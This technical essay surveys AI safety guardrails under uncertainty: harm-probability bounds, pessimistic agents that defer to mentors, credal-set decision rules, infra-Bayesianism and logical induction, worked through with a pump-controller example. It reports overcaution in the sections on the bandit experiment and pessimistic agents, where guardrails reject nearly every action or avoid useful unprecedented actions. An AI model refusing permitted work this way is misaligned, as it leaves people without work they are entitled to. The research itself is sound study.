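The set of plausible theories depends on a cut-off α between 0 and 1. With the theories ranked by posterior weight, a theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The set is finite when α is positive, because each theory in it raises the accumulated weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the accumulated weight can't exceed 1.

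The condition on the cut-off is

α < δ × P(true theory),

where P is the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight then always stays above α, so the theory always belongs to the set. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives is therefore at least the true probability, at every step and for every action the controller considers.

In the example with two theories, the second belongs to the set if α is at most 0.03. If both theories started with prior weight 0.5, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.025, so the set includes the second theory. With α = 0.1, the set would contain only the first theory, and the action would pass with a harm probability of 0.001.

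The guarantee becomes more restrictive when there are many theories. If the true theory has prior weight 1/1000 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. When the leading theory has weight 1/2, the set can then contain nearly 14,000 theories, any one of which can block an action. The designer must also know a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. This is possible with a uniform prior over a known list of theories, but not with a prior over all programs.

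Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't need a set. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by δ × P(true theory). For the two theories with even priors, it is 0.015/0.025 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 from the set. If the true theory had a prior weight of 1/1000, the bound would be 300, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

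### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a machine with ten arms that give random rewards. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and so does a hidden pattern. An arm's average reward is the number of features it shares with the pattern, and each reward varies around that average with variance 1. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 patterns, updates after every reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward.

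If a payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is close to the best arm's average reward, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of the limit C:

| Guardrail | Probability of harm compared with C | Result |
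|---|---|---|
| Cheating | that of the true theory, which the guardrail knows | almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | the posterior average | no deaths at low C, frequent deaths at higher C, generally less reward than cheating |
| Independent-data rule | that of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm | few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set | the highest in the set | depends strongly on α |

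Many agents died at C = 0.1 even with the guardrail that used the true probability of harm, because a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps gives a 93% risk overall. With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rejected few actions and the agents often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action even when C was raised, so agents rarely died but earned little reward. For values of α in between, its results were similar to those of the guardrail based on the average, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward.

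In a second test, with an agent that chose arms at random, the plausible-set bound held far more often than the theory guarantees. But when α was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, so the good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. With 1,024 equally probable patterns, the theory guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1024, and at values that small the guardrail rejects nearly everything. In this experiment, the rule with the proof was not clearly better than the plain average at any useful setting. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help.

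### Pessimism with a mentor

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent with a mentor. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes models from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. In the example with two theories, the agent includes the theory with weight 0.03 only if β is at least 0.97.

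At each step, the agent also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor decide if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. In the long run, the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches 0, and the agent does at least as well as the mentor and sometimes better. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails at random, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

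The proof that the agent respects precedent adds an imaginary world to the true one. For an event E that has never happened, let μ_E be a model that agrees with the true model μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. The two models make the same predictions while E has not happened, so the ratio c of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

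1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model.

If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period can raise the weight of the true model, but it can't raise c, because the two models agree throughout that period.

Unlike the 2024 guardrails, this agent doesn't need data about harm, but it avoids every unprecedented event simple enough for its models to detect, including good ones. If no mentor has ever flushed the pump, a sufficiently pessimistic controller probably won't be the first to do so, even if flushing would be very useful.

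### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) derives similar caution from ordinary expected utility. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Suppose L = 999, a familiar policy is worth 0.8, and a new policy would give either 1 forever or −999 forever. The agent would try the new policy only if it assigned the bad outcome a probability below 0.0002, so the range of rewards works like a limit on the probability of harm.

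The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. At each step t, it also has a probability of t^(−1/3) of starting a stretch in which it follows a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no simple event that a program can detect happens for the first time through the agent's own optimizing. Unlike the 2020 bound, their safety bound does not depend on the complexity of the environment. They also give a rate of learning, whereas the 2020 result covered only the limit. Over the first T steps, the agent is competitive with its best mentor except on a number of steps that grows slightly faster than T^(2/3).

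The bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of L, so a more cautious agent has a weaker performance guarantee. The agent's reliance on mentors also falls slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proposed schedule has the agent following mentors about 70% of the time around step one million, and still about 26% around step one billion.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses distance instead of a prior over worlds. The agent acts on its own in states close to those where it has already asked the mentor for help, and asks for help in all other states. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of its chances at each step. The goal is for the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's to approach 0 as the run gets longer. This is stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which requires the average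 loss per step to shrink but allows the total to keep growing. The average can shrink even if one of the losses destroys the pump.

Another line of work separates prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over competing theories to avoid overconfident predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a guardrail that withholds an output if its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. If the action in the two-theory example has a harm probability of 0.016 and abstaining has 0.001, the odds of harm are about 16 times higher for the action, a difference of 2.8 in natural log-odds. This guardrail could allow an action with a harm probability of 0.5 if abstaining were almost as dangerous, whereas an absolute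 limit of 0.05 would block it.

The theorem in that paper shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. It limits harm as judged by the exact posterior, which averages over theories. If the theory with weight 0.03 is true, the action causes harm half the time, but a predictor that reports the posterior probability of harm, 0.016, still meets the paper's standard.

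## Sets of measures when no single one is justified

An average over theories depends on their weights, and a designer may have no grounds for exact weights. The pump controller's prior of 0.1 has the same problem if the only records come from other plants, where 5% to 35% of valves were cracked. Nothing in those records favors 0.1 over 0.2. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich argues that reflection can't make up for missing information, so a probability may have to stay imprecise until new evidence arrives.

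A credal set K represents such a state of belief by many probability measures at once. Theorists usually require K to be closed, so that it contains its limit points, and convex, so that it contains every average of its members. For the pump, K has one measure for each prior credence in a crack from 0.05 to 0.35, and all of them agree about the sensor. A random variable f, such as the worth of an action, then has a lower and an upper expectation:

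lower E(f) = the minimum of E_P(f) over the measures P in K

upper E(f) = the maximum of E_P(f) over the measures P in K.

A bet that pays 1 if there is a crack has a lower expectation of 0.05 and an upper expectation of 0.35. A controller that uses the lower expectation to decide would buy the bet for at most 0.05 and sell it for at least 0.35. The Dutch book argument for a single measure assumes the same price for buying and selling.

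People's choices sometimes fit a credal set better than a single measure. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox with an urn of 300 balls, 100 of them red and the rest green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green to win £1,000, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". No single measure fits both preferences, because the first requires a credence in green below 1/3 and the second requires one above 1/3. If the credence in green can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectations are £333 for red, £0 for green, £667 for "green or blue" and £333 for "red or blue", which matches both preferences. The textbook also offers an explanation that keeps credences precise, in which people value a prize more when they know the odds of winning it, perhaps because known odds save them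 some thinking.

The standard way to update a credal set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to condition each measure that gave the evidence positive probability. For the pump this gives:

| Evidence | Credence in a crack | Value of running |
|---|---|---|
| no reading | 0.05 to 0.35 | −28.5 to 4.5 |
| ok | 0.012 to 0.107 | −1.76 to 8.73 |
| alarm | 0.30 to 0.81 | −79.3 to −22.6 |

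After an alarm, stopping is the better choice under every measure. After "ok", running is better under measures with a prior below 9/29 (about 0.31) and stopping is better under those with a prior above it, so the controller needs another rule to choose between them.

### Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality

Maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation. After "ok", running has a lower expectation of −1.76 and stopping has one of 0, so the controller stops. The rule evaluates each action by its expectation under the worst measure for that action, not by its worst outcome. Running the pump could always end in a loss of 100, but the controller would still run it if every measure gave a crack a low enough probability.

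If the controller may randomize, maximin gives the same value as maximizing expected utility under the least favorable measure in K, which is the one under which the best action has the lowest expected utility. *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities* (2025) uses the corresponding result for distributionally robust optimization, in which a learning system minimizes its worst-case loss over a set of distributions. Such a system learns what it would learn from the single distribution with the highest unavoidable loss. After "ok", the maximin controller behaves like one with a prior of 0.35. But the least favorable measure changes with the decision, so a single prior can't replace the credal set. For a bet on a crack, the least favorable measure is the one with a prior of 0.05.

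The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility. An action is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one measure in K. After "ok", both running and stopping qualify. *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 1994) applies the rule to systems that may have to decide before they finish calculating. In its example, going to the beach is best if the probability of rain is at most 0.5, and staying home is best if it is at least 0.5. The system starts with the range from 0 to 1. One inference narrows this to between 0.35 and 0.6, which leaves both actions admissible. A later one puts the probability between 0.55 and 0.95, which leaves only staying home. As more computation shrinks the set, it can remove admissible actions but never add any.

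Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favored, rules out an action only if some single alternative is better under every measure in K. When the only options are running and stopping the pump, it agrees with E-admissibility here. Now suppose the controller can also run the pump at half speed, which is worth 5 with a sound valve and −52 with a cracked one.

| Action after "ok" | Value, lowest credence in a crack | Value, highest credence in a crack | Maximin | E-admissible | Maximal |
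|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 8.73 | −1.76 | no | yes | yes |
| half speed | 4.34 | −1.09 | no | no | yes |
| stop | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

Half speed is maximal because running is worse than half speed at the high end of the range and stopping is worse at the low end. It isn't E-admissible because, at every credence, either running or stopping is better. A good reason to exclude it is that tossing a fair coin between running and stopping is worth 5 if the valve is sound and −50 if it is cracked.

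Comparing only the two ends of each action's range can exclude even fewer actions. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 1985) ranks one action above another when its lowest expected utility exceeds the other's highest. Running the pump and paying a pointless fee of 1 has an expected utility between −2.76 and 7.73. This test would not exclude that action, because its range overlaps with the range for running the pump without the fee. Maximality excludes it because skipping the fee is better by 1 under every measure.

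Maximin can also pick an action that is not E-admissible. Suppose the credence in a crack is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the controller can take a free bet that pays 1 if there is a crack, a free bet that pays 1 if there is not, or a certain 0.4. Each bet has a lower expectation of 0.3, so the controller takes the 0.4 under maximin, although under every measure one of the bets has an expectation of at least 0.5. If the controller can also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, doing so has an expectation of 0.5 under every measure, so it tosses the coin under maximin.

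### Paralysis and the edges of the set

After one "ok" reading, E-admissibility and maximality both leave the controller with two options, which is the kind of indecision credal sets are often criticized for. Pittarelli lists ways to choose between them, such as choosing at random, using maximin, or using the midpoint of the range. Maximin nearly always selects a single action, but that action may be to do nothing. After a second "ok", the highest credence in a crack is 0.026 and running the pump is worth at least 7.15, so the controller runs it. Even if the priors went up to 0.99, five "ok" readings would be enough.

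The caution becomes permanent if K contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1. However many "ok" readings arrive, some prior in K is close enough to 1 to keep the credence in a crack near 1. The controller therefore cannot learn from total ignorance, and the designer has to limit which priors K contains.

The boundary of the set looks as arbitrary as the choice of a single prior. The maximin controller runs after one "ok" if the highest prior is 0.31, but stops if it is 0.32. Loui and colleagues reply that a system should keep a sequence of sets, ordered by the risk that each leaves out the truth, and use the one with the least risk among those that settle the decision. In their example, someone has eaten four berries, all good, and must decide whether to eat another. At 99% confidence, eating is worth between about −17 and 10 and not eating between −5.5 and 0. These ranges overlap, so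 they don't settle the decision. At 75% confidence, the ranges are 0 to 10 and −3 to −1.5, so the person should eat. If no set with a tolerable risk of error settles the decision, the method recommends no action. The system no longer needs a single fixed width, but the tolerable risk is still a matter of judgment, and in the example it has to be as high as one in four.

*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set from data. A system with training sets from several sources can use the variation among them to construct a set of possible distributions, and the paper derives bounds on the system's errors. The range from 0.05 to 0.35 came from other plants in much the same way. The method still requires assuming that the next plant resembles the earlier ones.

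### Evidence that widens the set

In some cases, every possible observation makes credences less precise. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose good records put the credence that a valve is cracked at exactly 0.05. A new sensor detects cracks perfectly and shows red for a cracked valve and green for a sound one. But an electrician may have swapped its lamps, and the credence that he did could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Whether the lamp shows red or green, the credence in a crack becomes anything from 0.006 to 0.32.

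If the controller doesn't look, it values running at 4.5 and runs. If it looks, the lower expectation of running is about −25 whichever color it sees, so under maximin it stops and gets 0. It would therefore sacrifice up to 4.5 in value to avoid the reading, even if taking it used no resources. Good's theorem rules this out for an agent with a single measure.

Defenders answer that the range leaves out how each measure changed. The measure that makes a swap least likely moves to 0.32 after red and 0.006 after green, and the measure that makes a swap most likely does the reverse. Each measure's credences after the two colors still average to 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that lower and upper probabilities don't fully represent a credal set. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows rational agents to lose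 opinions as they gain evidence, so dilation isn't just an artifact of credal sets. These replies make the controller's new credences look reasonable, but it still gives up 4.5 by stopping.

Another response is to change the updating rule. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the measures that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. After one "ok", this leaves only the prior of 0.05, and the controller runs. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, calls this an extreme degree of selection and characterizes a family of rules between it and keeping every measure. These rules keep the priors that make the evidence likely enough. If the threshold is 80% of the highest probability, an "ok" removes priors above 0.297. Running is then worth at least 0.55, and the maximin controller runs.

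With the swapped lamps, however, maximum-likelihood updating avoids dilation but, oddly, makes the controller more confident that the valve is sound whichever color it sees. A red lamp is most probable if a swap is likely, and a green lamp is most probable if a swap is unlikely, so the controller's credence in a crack falls to 0.006 after either color.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

A maximin controller may also make a plan and then depart from it without learning anything unexpected. Suppose the plant pays a bonus of 30 whenever an alarm sounds for a cracked valve, whatever the controller does. If p is the prior credence in a crack, the bonus adds 24p to the value of every policy. Running only on "ok" is then worth 9 − 5p, which is at least 7.25. Always stopping is worth 24p, which could be as little as 1.2. Running only on "ok" is therefore the maximin choice among policies that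 don't randomize.

When the "ok" arrives, the bonus is no longer available. Running is worth between −1.76 and 8.73, as before, and the controller stops. In the plan, a high prior was bad for running but good for the bonus, so the two risks offset each other. Conditioning on the "ok" removes the branch with the bonus and leaves only the bad effect of a high prior on running.

Adam Elga's objection to using sets of measures involves a pair of bets. In a version about a pump valve, one contract gains 2 if the valve is sound and loses 8 if it is cracked, and the other loses 1 if it is sound and gains 9 if it is cracked. Together they gain 1 for certain. If the priors for a crack range from 0.05 to 0.35, the contracts' lower expectations are −1.5 and −0.5, so a controller that judges each contract separately by its lower expectation refuses both. A controller with any single prior would accept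 at least one. One reply is that the controller should choose a whole policy, since accepting both is worth 1 under every measure. Elga objects that whether to accept the second contract shouldn't depend on what the agent did about the first.

No simple change of updating rule solves every problem. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed in 2007 that no rule in a large class of updating rules consistent with Bayes' rule guarantees that maximin agents keep to their plans. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Zierhut 2019) studies traders who prefer one option to another only if all their priors agree. If these traders condition every prior on new information, they keep to their plans, but the information can create new uncertainty. Maximum-likelihood updating stops uncertainty from spreading but can't guarantee that traders keep to their plans.

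### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced it in 2020. An ordinary posterior can settle on a bad theory when the prior excludes the truth. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes using hypotheses that specify only a property of the world, such as "every other symbol is 0". Each hypothesis is the set of all measures that have the property. For an agent that acts, a hypothesis assigns each policy a set of measures on histories, and the policy's value is the lower expectation over that set.

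The agent can give its hypotheses ordinary prior weights w₁, w₂, … and choose the policy that maximizes

w₁ × (lower expectation under hypothesis 1) + w₂ × (lower expectation under hypothesis 2) + …

This partly answers the objection about paralysis. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen gives every policy the same worst case, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the hypotheses are learnable and the true environment has a property that one of them describes, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least nearly as much as that property guarantees. The guarantee can be worthless if the property is too loose. The rule resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, but their agent uses the posterior weights of exact models to select its set.

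To make the agent keep to its plans, the theory adds information to each measure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the result for finite problems. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability measure, λ is a scale of zero or more, and b is an offset of zero or more. It gives a value function f the number

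λ × E_μ(f) + b,

and the lower expectation is the smallest such number in the set. When the agent observes L, each pair changes to

(λμ restricted to L, b + λ × E_μ(value of the histories outside L)).

The restricted measure is not scaled back up, so a measure that gave L a low probability counts for less. The offset records what the plan would have earned if L had not happened.

In the pump example with the bonus, the probability of an "ok" is 0.865 under the lowest prior and 0.655 under the highest. The branch with the alarm was worth 1.2 and 8.4 under those priors, respectively.

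| Action after "ok" | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.35 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0.865 × 8.73 + 1.2 = 8.75 | 0.655 × (−1.76) + 8.4 = 7.25 | 7.25 |
| stop | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 8.4 = 8.4 | 1.2 |

The controller runs, as it planned, because the values in the table are the same as those of the two policies before the reading. A final step rescales the set so that a constant value of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant value of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. This subtracts the same number from every total and divides by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. With a single measure, the offset is the same for every action, so it makes no difference and the rule reduces to conditionalization.

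Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the offset alone determines the agent's choice. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Among plans without randomization, always saying "tails" is best, with a worst case of 0.5. After heads, ordinary updating leaves the agent indifferent, since either answer could earn 0. With offsets of 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, the worst case is 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads".

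A drawback of the offset is that it ties beliefs to values, since it depends on the utility function and on what the agent would have done in the other branch. A critic could also ask why a controller that has seen "ok" should care about a bonus it can no longer get. Defenders answer that learning guarantees are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an agent designed to meet them must act consistently with that standpoint. Someone who thinks that only the remaining histories matter will reject this answer and consider the change of plan correct.

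The theory also covers predictors. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set contains one environment where the agent is predicted to take one box and the closed box is full, and another where it is predicted to take both and the closed box is empty. An agent that contradicts the prediction gets an infinite reward, known as Nirvana, so its worst case is the environment where the prediction is correct. There, an agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets $1,000, so taking one box is the maximin choice. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend over their own introduction, covers repeated versions of such problems. It also covers decision processes in which each transition has a credal set instead of exact probabilities. An agent can then leave detailed dynamics out of its model of the world and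 still have a performance guarantee.

### The 2026 experiments

The May 2026 paper on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning reports the first implementation of such an agent, for repeated choices in which the world has no changing state. The agent stores only the corners of its set of measures, which is enough because the minimum always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new corners.

One experiment checked the implementation by giving the agent a single measure and testing it on four two-armed machines that pay 0 or 1. The agent's choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent, and so did its regret, which is the reward an agent loses relative to the best policy for the true environment.

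In another, an unknown mechanism could reset the arms' probabilities of paying 1 at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one of the four corners of the allowed range, and only the corner with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 favors the first arm. The paper acknowledges that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the comparison shows only that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior.

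The third experiment was a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An evidential agent would also have taken one box when the predictor was accurate.

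The last experiment tested learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm that gave rewards more often also sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary credences about the arms but none about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both, and chose arms either greedily or by Thompson sampling.

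| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65.0% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
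| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Even if a Bayesian agent lost 960 in every risky world, those worlds would add only 9.6 to its average regret in this mostly safe setting.

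The wrong prior was also extreme. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm would then be worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world and 0.7 in a safe one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. An agent that knows which arm pays more should avoid the trapped arm once its credence in a risky world exceeds 0.04, so a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.1 on a risky world would probably have been cautious too.

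The agents' hypotheses in this experiment covered both safe and risky worlds, so it tested a wrong prior over known possibilities. It didn't test the case that motivated the theory, in which no hypothesis describes the world exactly. The paper also didn't compare its agent with a maximin agent that conditions each measure in the ordinary way, so the results don't show whether the offsets helped. The offsets matter most when a plan links several decisions, but the paper leaves multi-step decisions, continuous states and large sets of hypotheses to future work. Its bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of steps.

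## Computing credences, and how far current AI systems have them

A controller with a set of measures has more to compute than one with a single measure, but neither can represent uncertainty about mathematics with probability measures on histories, however fast its hardware. A mathematical truth holds in every history, so the event that it is true is Ω, which has probability 1 whether or not anyone has found a proof.

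Suppose a stress simulation of the pump takes a week to run, and the controller knows the program and its inputs. The output is the same in every history, so the measure gives "the simulation will report a safe valve" a probability of 1 or 0 even before anyone knows the result. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people are sure of, so the axioms require them to be sure of the answer too. Two ideal Bayesians who cared only about winning would never play out a game of chess, because they would already know the result of perfect play. They would agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

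The Dutch book argument also requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the bookmaker in de Finetti's version only has to know a logical fact that the agent has missed. For example, an agent that charges 0.50 for a bet paying 1 if 181 × 457 = 82,717 is certain to lose 0.50, because the equation is true.

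A designer could represent doubt by adding histories in which the simulation gives the wrong output. The designer would then have to decide how much weight to give these impossible histories and when the controller should discard them.

### Credences from an unfinished search

One approach treats the progress of a computation as evidence. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, apply it to a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The program searches for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. If it covers the whole search space without finding one, the conclusion follows. Let w be the claim that the conclusion follows, and s the share of the space covered so far without a counterexample. Then

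P(w | s) = P(w) / [P(w) + P(s | not w) × (1 − P(w))].

Suppose w is the claim "the inspection records imply that the valve is sound", with a prior of 1/2. If w is false, the valve is cracked and there is one counterexample, equally likely to be anywhere in the space, so P(s | not w) = 1 − s. The controller can act now or finish the search first.

| Share searched | Credence in w | Value of acting now | Value of finishing first | Gain from finishing |
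|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Horvitz and Klein define the net expected value of computation as the gain from finishing the search minus the loss from the delay. The controller should finish the search if this value is positive.

The estimate of P(s | not w) came from running the program on many randomly generated problems. The method therefore needs a search space of known size and earlier runs on similar problems. It also assumes that the controller applies Bayes' rule without error. Deciding how long to compute itself takes computation, and researchers usually limit this computation by looking only a short way ahead.

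### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give a more general method, which assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it daily. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The definition has four parts:

- A deductive process publishes more theorems each day.
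- A market sets a computable price between 0 and 1 for each sentence each day.
- A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at those prices. The time it takes to work out its strategy for day n must grow no faster than a polynomial in n.
- The plausible worlds on day n are the assignments of "true" and "false" to sentences that agree with every theorem published so far and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

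A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5, and it gains 0.50 every day from then on. Its profits grow without limit, so the market fails the criterion. Unlike an agent that satisfies de Finetti's condition, a logical inductor may lose money on its mistakes, as long as no trader can make unlimited profits from them at bounded risk.

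Traders' orders must also change continuously with prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader that bought it below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm first gives each trader a budget, scaling down its orders so that it can't lose more than a fixed amount in any plausible world. It then combines the traders into one, giving smaller weights to those later in the list, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below 1, so it can't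 exploit the market. No single trader can either, because if one could, the combined trader could too.

The criterion implies that each sentence's price converges, because a trader could otherwise keep profiting by buying when it was low and selling when it was high. It also implies that the limiting prices form a probability measure on the worlds consistent with all the theorems, and that they are strictly between 0 and 1 for any sentence the theory can neither prove nor refute. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 as n grows.

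A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before proofs of its instances are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for any input is to run the program on it, and each run takes far longer than the one before. Let φₙ be the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, and collect a profit of at least 0.1. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 1, even if the proof takes centuries.

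A controller cannot use any of this to judge how far to trust a price today. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices on finitely many days are changed to arbitrary values. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. Then anyone could find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a margin whose computed day is followed by a day on which the price is below 1 by more than that margin. Finding such a day would show that there is no proof. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a number below 1. This is impossible, because no program can decide provability in a theory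 that can describe computations.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and it doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next.

### From exact posteriors to estimates

The universal prior is uncomputable for a related reason. It gives a sequence x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that is still running will ever print x. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that prints x. The total never exceeds the true value and converges to it, but there is no general way to tell how much weight is still missing.

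Conditional probabilities are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals and its estimate can rise or fall as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far give "alarm next" a total weight of 0.01 and "ok next" a weight of 0.03, so the estimated probability of an alarm is 0.25. If programs with a combined weight of 0.02 then print "alarm", the estimate rises to 0.50. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) reaches a similar result for probabilities of logical sentences, constructing a measure whose conditional probabilities a program can approximate in the limit, but with no guarantee of how quickly the estimates converge.

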